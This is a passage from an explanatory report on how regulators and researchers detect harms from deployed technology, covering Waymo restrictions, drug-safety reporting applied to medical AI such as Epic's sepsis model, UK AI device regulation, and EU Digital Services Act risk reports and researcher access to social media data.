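When Waymo has no repair ready, it can restrict where its cars go. It stopped freeway trips nationwide soon after California's ban. Earlier in 2026 it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps because its cars might drive into floodwater on faster roads. According to NHTSA, all affected cars had these restrictions by 20 April, while the permanent remedy was still in development. A company that sells software to thousands of independent users would find it much harder to stop one risky use while allowing the rest.

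Recall law then requires the company to describe the defect and its remedy publicly, and lets NHTSA reopen the matter if the remedy fails. This process is slower than the repair, but it prevents the company from closing the case on its own. NHTSA still mostly responds to faults that have already appeared on the road. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the federal government was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles should behave. Such rules could require a company to test its cars around school buses before each major release.

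The Austin school district had some of the best evidence but none of these powers. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school, but could not order the company to. The car that passed the bus on 12 January did so during the morning pick-up.

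## Medical AI: the model of drug safety monitoring

Harm from a medicine is harder to recognise than a car illegally passing a stopped school bus, because the people who take the medicine are usually ill already and some would have got worse anyway. Drug regulators have worked on this problem for about sixty years. People who want to monitor medical AI, such as programs that look for strokes on brain scans, often start from the regulators' methods.

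### How regulators find side effects that trials miss

The UK set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world. Many other countries have similar schemes, which generally work like this:

1. A doctor, pharmacist or patient suspects that a medicine caused harm and reports it. They do not need proof.
2. The regulator enters the report in a shared database, using standard terms for the medicine and the harm.
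3. Software searches the database for harms that people report unusually often with one medicine.
4. Specialists read the individual reports. They check how soon the harm followed the first dose, what else the patient was taking, and whether the patient recovered after stopping.
5. If the suspicion survives, researchers compare people who took the medicine with similar people who did not, using health records or a new trial.
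6. If the evidence is strong enough, the regulator adds a warning, restricts the medicine or withdraws it. In an emergency it can act before the studies are finished.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Reporting schemes can still work because a popular medicine has millions of users, so the remaining 6% may be enough to show a pattern.

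### The proportional reporting ratio

The search in step 3 often uses the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of one product's reports that name a given harm with the share for all other products:

[a/(a+b)] ÷ [c/(c+d)]

| | Reports naming the harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other products | c = 500 | d = 49,500 | 50,000 |

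(20/400) ÷ (500/50,000) = 5% ÷ 1% = 5

If the product were like the others, about four of its 400 reports would mention the harm, but 20 do. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) described the method in *Use of proportional reporting ratios*. They counted a result as a signal if the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three cases, and a statistical test showed that chance was an unlikely explanation. The example easily meets all three conditions. When they tried the method on 15 new drugs in the UK, it produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably caused by the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation.

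The 5% is a share of reports and, as with the published crash reports, the data do not include how much the product is used. A ratio of 5 therefore does not mean that the product's users are five times as likely to be harmed.

The ratio also depends on what else people report. Suppose the product is software and users send in another 1,600 reports about failed logins. Now 20 of 2,000 reports mention the harm, which is 1%, so the ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears, even though patients are no safer. Medical software probably attracts many more such complaints than pills do, so an analyst has to separate out the reports of technical faults before calculating the ratio.

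### Does the method suit software?

In 2021 Peter Embi, an American specialist in medical informatics, proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing harm from algorithms in healthcare. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* develops the comparison with drugs, pointing out that doctors widely prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, but still monitor them. The results of a machine-learning model should therefore be monitored even when its workings are obscure.

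The comparison is also weaker because a software company may change its product every month, whereas a tablet made this year should contain the same active ingredient as one made last year. Suppose a scan-reading program has 400 reports, ten of them about its newest version. Three of those ten involve a certain error, as do three of the 390 about older versions. Across all versions, 6 of 400 reports involve the error, or 1.5%. If the share for all other products is 1%, the ratio is 1.5, too low to count as a signal. For the newest version alone, the share is 30% and the ratio is 30. An analyst can see this only if the reports include the version number, which a busy doctor may not know.

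The same version of the software can also perform differently at two hospitals, because their scanners, patients and staff differ. It can get worse at one hospital without being changed. This is called drift, and it may happen because the hospital buys a new scanner or starts recording blood tests differently or treating a different mix of patients.

Of the differences between drugs and medical AI, the hardest for a reporting scheme to handle is that AI errors often look like ordinary clinical errors. A doctor whose patient develops a rash after starting a new tablet will probably suspect the tablet. But when a radiologist using AI misses a tumour, nobody may think to report the software, because radiologists also miss tumours without it. The patient may not know that the hospital used AI.

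Software has a large advantage over drugs because it can record every case it handles. A hospital can count how often it used a program and compare the program's answers with what happened to the patients, which gives an error rate that voluntary reports cannot provide. In February 2026, eight organisations, mostly companies working on healthcare AI, discussed monitoring at a roundtable for the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. They thought the Yellow Card scheme poorly suited to AI and wanted products with built-in logs, along with reporting from within patients' electronic records. They also considered reports from clinicians insufficient on their own. Companies have an interest in keeping control of the data, but the history of one widely used warning tool supports their view that clinicians' reports are not enough.

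### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from their health record. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it by 2021, when Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Until then, there was little independent evidence about the model's accuracy, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had not reviewed it.

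The researchers examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They used the records to identify which patients had developed sepsis, then checked whether the model's score had reached 6 before the sepsis began. That threshold was within the range Epic recommended.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
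| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It also flagged 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. Many of the patients it correctly flagged were already receiving treatment. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient. Nurses who get that many unhelpful alerts may start to ignore them all.

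These results come from one hospital, and researchers define the onset of sepsis in different ways. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but also caused more false alarms. It would not have changed how the model ranked patients, which was much less accurate than Epic's own figures had indicated.

A Yellow Card scheme would probably not have revealed this. A doctor whose patient developed sepsis without an alert had no reason to think the model was missing two in three cases. The Michigan researchers found out because they had the records of every patient, including the 31,484 whom the model had not flagged.

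The same hospital also experienced drift when the Covid-19 pandemic changed its mix of patients. In April 2020 it switched the alerts off because the model was producing so many spurious ones, as Finlayson and colleagues recount in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the daily number of alerts rose by 43% in the early weeks of the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since severe Covid can cause sepsis, but staff had to deal with all of them while also coping with the pandemic.

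In October 2022, about 16 months after the Michigan study, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. No regulator had ordered the change. In a later Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested the original model on about 77,000 hospital stays. When they left out the scores it gave after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, it ranked patients about as well as a coin toss. This suggested that the model was weak partly because it relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. The finding is little guide to the newer version, which each hospital has to test for itself.

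### What the American device database contains

The FDA collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

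Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE for reports on about 950 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market between 2010 and 2023. They found fewer than a thousand reports, nearly all about a handful of products, so most of the devices had none. Those devices may have been safe or little used, or their errors may have looked like the doctors' own, and there is no way to tell which from the database.

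The concentration of reports in a few products also undermines the proportional reporting ratio, because an analyst who compares a new scan reader with "all other AI devices" is in effect comparing it with those products.

Many reports lacked basic information. The form also classifies each event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. These categories work well for a pump that stops, but if a program becomes less accurate for older women at one hospital, staff may not consider it a malfunction because the program is still running exactly as its makers designed it. Babic and colleagues want the FDA to collect information about such changes in performance.

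Even a completed report may not show whether the AI was at fault. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports about devices that contain AI. Handley and colleagues judged that the AI might have contributed in 108 cases (25%) and that another 148 reports (34%) contained too little information to decide. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues traced 82% of 266 events to the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality image. Mistakes in how people used the devices accounted for only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm. An investigator who looks only at the algorithm would therefore miss many of the problems.

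*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) links 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of the device's authorisation. So manufacturers do find and correct some faults early, often without a patient's report. But a recall still depends on someone recognising a defect, so a slow decline in a device's performance at a single hospital is unlikely to lead to one.

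### The UK plan for staged authorisation

In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the UK, set up the commission for which the companies held their roundtable. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the main proposal, staged authorisation, to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and within tight limits. The manufacturer would get fuller authorisation after the model had proved safe and effective with real patients.

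The first hospitals would be those that can show they are ready for AI, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. This is sensible for the patients involved, but it limits what the first stage can reveal. A tool that works well at a teaching hospital with its own data scientists may do worse at a small hospital with older equipment. A supervised stage with 10,000 patients could also miss rare harms, like any trial of that size. Both are reasons to keep monitoring after full authorisation, which the commission also recommends. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on the MHRA's own experiments with AI devices, found that controlled tests do not adequately reproduce performance in real use, and advised makers to design the monitoring from the outset.

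Several other recommendations deal with weaknesses of the drug model:

- Manufacturers would publish or submit performance reports more regularly, and would have a set procedure for reporting that a product is getting worse.
- The MHRA would be able to authorise planned updates in advance, so that a company could improve its model without starting again.
- The MHRA would improve the Yellow Card scheme, and the public would be able to search for safety information about a particular AI device, including incidents.
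- Manufacturers that break the rules could face fines.
- Some products that manufacturers now place in the lowest risk class themselves would need more scrutiny before use.

The Yellow Card scheme already covers medical devices, including those with AI, but some health professionals who answered the commission's call for evidence did not know this. Others blamed heavy workloads for the under-reporting of safety incidents. A reminder in the patient's electronic record could help with both problems if it took only a few seconds to use.

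The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) summarises 761 responses. Between 61% and 68% of each main group, including industry, thought the existing rules on monitoring after sale were insufficient. The groups disagreed much more about regulation in general. Among patients and the public, 77% thought the current framework was too loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought it was too restrictive. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not represent the whole population, but they suggest that monitoring is one of the easier reforms to agree on.

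### Safety bodies, industry and the government

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) welcomed the plan. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) asks for easy ways for patients and staff to raise concerns, and supports guidance for manufacturers on how people actually use their products. In *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, written for the charity Patient Safety Learning, Flashman (2026) describes the plan as a "rebalancing of evidence towards the post-market phase". Patients would get new tools sooner, but more of the evidence about risk would come from using those tools to treat them. This trade-off is defensible only if someone reads the evidence promptly and can stop the tool's use.

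Industry liked the plan too. ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, stressed predictable rules and a clearer route from approval to use in hospitals. The BioIndustry Association wanted safeguards in proportion to risk. Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said it had seen performance change once systems were in routine use. The company would gain business from compulsory monitoring, but its observation fits what happened in Michigan.

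The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). That day the MHRA opened applications for a third round of its experiments, this time on monitoring devices after sale (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). It also promised draft guidance on updates by December 2026 and a consultation in 2027 on which products count as AI devices and how risky they are (Healthcare Today, *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, 2026). Staged authorisation has not begun, so nobody knows how quickly it would detect a failing model.

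The consultation matters because the device rules do not cover every AI tool in a hospital. "Ambient voice" software listens to a patient's appointment and drafts the notes. If it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to check, the MHRA does not regulate it as a medical device. Yet a summary that leaves out an allergy could lead another doctor to prescribe the wrong drug months later. HSSIB has begun investigating the use of these tools in hospitals and could find such problems. The National AI Commission also discussed how to oversee AI that people use without a doctor, according to its minutes. This could include chatbots used for emotional support, whose effects would not appear in hospital records.

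### Who pays for local monitoring

The commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out what each must do to control the risks. Without such terms, the work tends to fall on frontline staff. At the roundtable, companies themselves warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", taking the blame for errors in systems they did not design. A contract can divide the work but does not fund it, and a manufacturer that has to do more may charge the hospital more.

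The fairest way to divide the cost of monitoring is probably by who has the data. The manufacturer should pay to track its product across all its customers, because it profits from the sales and knows when it changed the software. A hospital has to pay for some checks itself, since only its staff can look up what happened to its patients. A public body should compare rival products, because no manufacturer wants to pay for a study that may favour a competitor.

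Long-term public funding for the MHRA's regulation of AI is uncertain. An independent advisory council had earlier asked the government to commit to funding the MHRA long term so that it could regulate AI properly. The government accepted this only "in principle", HTN reported, and pointed to £1 million towards its first experiments with AI devices. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the charity that supplied much of the commission's research, doubts that regulation alone will be enough. She said the real test was whether the NHS has the staff, skills and systems to monitor AI on the scale now needed.

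*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips et al., 2022) proposes that hospitals set up special units to monitor and update their algorithms, using methods they already apply to the quality of care. A large teaching hospital could do this, but a small one may lack both the specialists and enough patients to detect a decline. Suppose a small hospital treats 50 people with sepsis a year and its warning tool normally catches 60% of them, or 30. By chance alone, the number could easily vary between 23 and 37. If the tool deteriorated and caught only 50%, or 25 people, the result would look like an ordinary year. Twenty such hospitals together would have 1,000 cases and would expect the tool to catch between about 570 and 630, so a fall to 500 would be obvious.

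Pooling figures is therefore the most useful thing small hospitals can do, as long as they all define sepsis the same way and record the software version. A regional health authority or a group of hospitals could employ one analyst for all of them. Some of the necessary software is free. In 2024 Epic released programs that hospitals can use to test models on their own patients.

A small hospital can also take several precautions by itself:

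- It can run the tool silently for a few weeks before showing staff the results, and compare its answers with what happened to the patients.
- It can insist on a contract that requires notice of every update and lets the hospital switch the tool off without a penalty.
- It can review a random sample of records each year, including patients whom the tool did not flag. If each record takes 15 minutes, 200 records take 50 hours.
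- It can decide in advance who will look into complaints, what result would make it stop using the tool, and how staff will work without it.

*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* likewise recommends writing down a tool's expected performance, alarm thresholds and conditions for withdrawal before it goes into use. These decisions are harder to make once staff depend on the tool.

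The pooled figures can still hide a fault at a single hospital, so the analyst should also compare each hospital with the rest and call any that look unusual. If the tool has caught only 20 of the 50 patients it should have caught at a hospital, staff can switch it off without waiting for another year of figures.

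## Social media feeds: risk reports and outside researchers

A hospital can check a sepsis tool against its records of which patients later developed sepsis. Nobody keeps a comparable record for a social media feed, the stream of posts that a platform's software picks and ranks for each user. Critics fear that feeds make voters more hostile to one another, sway elections and weaken people's ability to pay attention. Such an effect may be tiny for each person and still matter to a country. If a change in the ranking kept one in every 500 voters at home on election day, an electorate of five million would lose 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. Those who stayed at home would probably say it was because they were busy, not because of the feed.

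Individual users can't report an effect like this, because it shows up only when someone compares large groups of people whose feeds differ. Only the platform can easily make that comparison. The EU's Digital Services Act therefore requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own services and gives outside researchers a way to obtain data.

### The yearly cycle

The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population use each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, TikTok, X and Google among the companies covered. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine.

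Every year each company must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design or use of its service, including its algorithms. The Act names the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being. A company must also assess these risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It must then reduce the risks, for example by changing how it ranks posts.

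The company chooses and pays an independent auditor to check its compliance once a year. If the auditor finds problems, the company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. It must publish its risk assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit.

The Commission can request information, open an investigation and issue preliminary findings, which the company may contest. In a final decision, the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to change the service. The company can avoid a fine by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding.

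The Act covers "actual" as well as foreseeable effects on elections and well-being, so a platform cannot ignore a harm because nobody predicted it. But the platform assesses its own risks, and outsiders read the results late, when the feed may have changed many times. The first companies assessed their risks in 2023, and their reports had only recently come out when the European Commission (2024) discussed them with campaign groups that December.

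### What the reports contain

Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that child safety dominates the 2026 reports. Most companies now compare their practices with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. Google added unhealthy relationships with chatbots and the use of AI by people thinking about suicide. The companies added these new harms after others had drawn attention to them.

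X acknowledges in its report that AI makes intimate fakes cheaper to produce. It mostly treats them as coming from elsewhere, although the Commission is investigating images made by X's own chatbot, Grok. TikTok reports labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Nobody can tell whether the labelling works without an estimate of how many AI-generated videos TikTok failed to label.

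Auditors can be tougher than their position suggests. For the second year in a row, Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, found that the site was failing to protect minors. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument but cannot require the checks.

Researchers complain most about the methods for assessing risk. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) argues that frameworks for assessing systemic risks are missing, and that the Act does not settle which rights should come first or which indicators would show that a platform had infringed them. After the first round of reports, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, an alliance of campaign groups, objected that companies concentrated on what users post and paid too little attention to the design of their own services. The European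 Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) similarly concludes that the Act has not yet made it clearer whether platforms' safeguards on advertising work.

A more useful report on a video feed might give the share of 14-year-olds for whom at least half the videos shown in an hour were about weight loss, before and after a change to the ranking. Outsiders could then judge the change and compare platforms.

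### How a researcher obtains data

Before the Act, researchers depended on the platforms' goodwill, which was declining. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X, then called Twitter, withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, a year later.

Article 40 of the Act now offers two routes. Researchers who want public data, such as posts that anyone can read, apply directly to the platform. This route is also open to researchers at non-profit organisations. To obtain internal data, such as records of which posts the platform showed to whom, a researcher needs the approval of a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. The procedure combines the Act's own rules with those in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*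 (2025):

1. The researcher writes an application that specifies the data and explains why the project needs them. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator, sets out the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
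2. The application goes to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is often Ireland. Researchers can also apply through the coordinator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and passes it on.
3. The coordinator in the platform's country decides whether the applicant qualifies. The data must be necessary and proportionate for studying a systemic risk in the EU or the measures against it. If the answer is yes, the coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request.
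4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, on one of two grounds. Either it does not have the data, or sharing them would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
5. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide whether to amend the request.
6. The researcher receives the data on the terms of the request, which may allow access only inside a secure computer system.

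A coordinator can turn an application down, but a platform cannot refuse a request just because it dislikes the research. This shifts real power away from platforms, but the process works best for known harms because applicants have to specify the data in advance. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites a warning from Botero Arcila and colleagues that researchers may not know enough about a platform's records to say precisely what they need. Platforms are now preparing catalogues of their data, which should help, although researchers will still have to work out which harms to look for.

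### Requests since October 2025

Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since 29 October 2025. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to dig.watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*. Most concerned social media, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. Coordinators were still assessing the applications when the Commission met the platforms that day to help launch the first requests.

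Forty-nine is a modest number for the whole EU, given that 116 researchers had answered a Coimisiún na Meán survey about their data needs a year earlier. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) had predicted a slow start, partly because researchers care about method and independence while regulators and company lawyers worry about liability. It also says that younger or poorly funded researchers often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the months of work and legal advice that applying for data takes.

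Researchers have been able to request public data from platforms since 2023, with mixed results. *Puppets or partners?* cites an evaluation by Santini and colleagues that found platforms delaying or refusing requests. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that platforms commonly justify refusals by arguing that the project does not exclusively serve the study of systemic risks in the EU. Researchers who are granted access may still not see what users see, because the Act does not clearly define "publicly accessible" data and platforms decide which formats, account types and older posts to include.

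The Commission has punished one company, X, for obstructing researchers, fining it €120 million in December 2025 for breaches that included this one. *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes the remedy, which the Commission approved in July 2026. X promised to screen applications faster, provide public data free of charge, and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping, or automatically copying, public posts. The European Board for Digital Services, on which the national coordinators sit, considered the plan insufficient, in particular X's arrangements for auditing it. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan. By then, researchers will have waited about three years since the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023.

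In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Meta settled part of its case in November 2026, but the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* mentions only the reporting of illegal content and complaints about moderation.

### TikTok's feed and addictive design

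TikTok's "For You" feed shows one short video after another and learns from what the user watches. A teenager who lingers on videos about sadness or dieting may soon see little else, an effect known as a rabbit hole. Individuals can sometimes notice this harm. Young people and bereaved parents described it to Amnesty International, and Dittmer (2026) summarises that research in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*

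| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Amnesty publishes its first major study of TikTok's rabbit holes |
| February 2024 | The Commission opens an investigation of TikTok |
| October 2025 | Amnesty publishes further research on depressive and suicidal content |
| February 2026 | Preliminary findings against TikTok on addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay |
| July 2026 | Similar findings against Facebook and Instagram |
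| 6 November 2026 | Preliminary findings against TikTok on rabbit holes |

In its November findings, the Commission treats a poor risk assessment as a breach in itself. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports the Commission's conclusion that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommendations could create or worsen the problem, and had not taken effective measures against it. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to the preferences users state, and make the controls easier to find. In the Commission's view, the existing "not interested" button does little to reduce harmful recommendations.

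TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said its users have direct control over what they see. It can still defend itself before the Commission decides. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta faces a demand to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll and could be fined up to $12 billion.

Three years after Amnesty's first study, the Commission had not yet ordered a change to any of these feeds. *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) reports that fines under the Act totalled €870 million by December 2026, 86% of it against the shopping sites AliExpress and Temu. The remaining €120 million was X's, so no company has yet paid a fine over the design of a feed.

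### Experiments with the platform's help

To show that a feed causes an effect, researchers need to change it for some people at random and leave it alone for others. Meta let academics do this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues report on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, some of them saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources.

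Around the election, Facebook changed its usual ranking with emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?*, found that these measures cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by about a quarter. The comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than Facebook's feed normally contained. This weakens any claim that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation in ordinary times. It also leaves open whether the normal ranking would have changed attitudes more.

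Even with a stable algorithm, the experiment could not measure how a ranking affects what people write. If the ranking rewards anger, politicians and newspapers may write angrier posts for everyone, and switching it off for a few thousand people does not change those posts.

Researchers who work with a platform get large samples and accurate logs, which could in principle reveal an impact nobody had listed. But the company knows what the logs contain and decides whether the study happens. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

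### Experiments without permission

Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) changed participants' X feeds without the company's cooperation. For their *Science* paper, *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, they recruited 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension then moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others, while comparison groups kept the normal order.

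After ten days, participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less of the hostile material felt about two points warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers described this as comparable to roughly three years of change in American attitudes.

Two points is far too little for a user to notice. Suppose that a person's rating typically moves by 10 points between one survey and the next for unrelated reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect at the usual standard of significance, an experiment needs this many people in each group:

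2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 2² ≈ 392

The result does not contradict the Facebook study, which changed the whole ranking and so removed some hostile posts while adding other political ones. The X experiment isolated one kind of post, but it was short, covered only people who use X in a desktop browser, and could not show whether the effect lasted.

For *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American users in 2023 to spend seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, which required no extension. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some issues, but people who switched away from it did not shift in the other direction. One reason may be that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in the chronological feed. The same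 caution applies to the Facebook experiment, since switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects.

Independent experimenters can test for a harm that the platform would rather not study, and can start as soon as they suspect it. They still have to choose what to change in the feed and what to ask participants. If they keep both the survey answers and the posts that participants saw, other researchers can use this data later to study new questions.

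### Donated data

In a data donation project, volunteers give researchers a record of what a platform showed them or what they did on it. This can reveal an impact that nobody has listed, because researchers don't have to choose an experimental treatment first. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, asked 26 volunteers to install a browser add-on and follow a selection of professional content creators on Instagram. Duportail, Kayser-Bril and colleagues (2020) found in *Undress or Fail* that pictures of women in underwear or swimwear, or of bare-chested men, made up 21% of the creators' posts but 30% of those in the volunteers' feeds. A creator could not make this comparison, because they see only how their own pictures perform. Facebook, which owned Instagram, called the research flawed. With so few volunteers, the figures were only suggestive and called for a larger study.

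AlgorithmWatch later recruited about 1,500 volunteers. In 2021 Facebook told the group that the project broke Facebook's terms of service, and AlgorithmWatch shut the project down that July for fear of being sued. In August, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose volunteers were collecting the political advertisements they saw. Facebook cited privacy and its obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. An official at the agency replied that the order did not prevent such research.

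European users have a firmer right to the data that platforms hold about them, because EU data protection law lets them download a copy and pass it on. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations Using Data Donations* (Zannettou and colleagues, 2024) used such files from 347 TikTok users and found that daily use tended to grow the longer people had been on the app. These files can cover a period before anyone suspected a problem, which no new experiment can do. But they may omit videos that the platform offered and the user never opened, and the people who volunteer their data may differ from other users.

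Browser add-ons still have weaker legal protection. Article 40 protects access to public data, and X has promised to lift its contractual ban on scraping for eligible researchers. But these protections may not cover a personalised feed, which is not clearly public even when every post in it is. An explicit right for users to record their own feeds and donate the results would close this gap. The Commission opened a six-week consultation on the Digital Services Act on 4 December 2026, and Scott reports that the review will consider what role outside groups should play in enforcement.

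### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Platforms have good reason to worry about privacy. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about 270,000 people installed an academic's personality quiz on Facebook, and the app collected data on up to 87 million people, mostly friends of those users who had never agreed to it. Nobody checked the quiz's privacy safeguards before Facebook handed over the data. A donated feed also contains other people's posts. Researchers can reduce the risk by removing names on the volunteer's computer and keeping only the data the study needs. For internal data, the coordinator checks these safeguards before the platform hands anything over.

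Privacy law also restricts the platforms. The largest ones must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, says platforms should present this feed fairly and not collect data to profile people while they use it. A company that profiles its users has a weak case for claiming that their privacy rules out any outside study of the results.

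The security objection is strongest for the ranking code and spam-detection rules, because disclosing them would help people cheat the system. Researchers can answer most questions about a feed's effects without either. To study rabbit holes, for example, a researcher needs to know which videos TikTok recommended, in what order, and how old the users were. The researcher can work with that information on a secure system that does not allow copying.

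Companies can also fairly object to publishing details that a competitor could use. Article 40 deals with this by excluding commercial researchers and letting the coordinator settle disputes over trade secrets. But if coordinators accept claims of secrecy too readily, researchers will get only the data that companies consider harmless, and the Act gives the public no easy way to check what the companies withheld.

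## Chatbots and mental health crises: an impact few had planned for

Two people can compare what a social media feed shows them, but a conversation with a chatbot is private and nobody else has the same one. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots every week. Some came to believe that the chatbot was conscious, that it had helped them make a great discovery, or that people around them were plotting against them. Psychiatrists call a false belief a delusion if the person holds on to it whatever the evidence. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, in which someone loses touch with reality.

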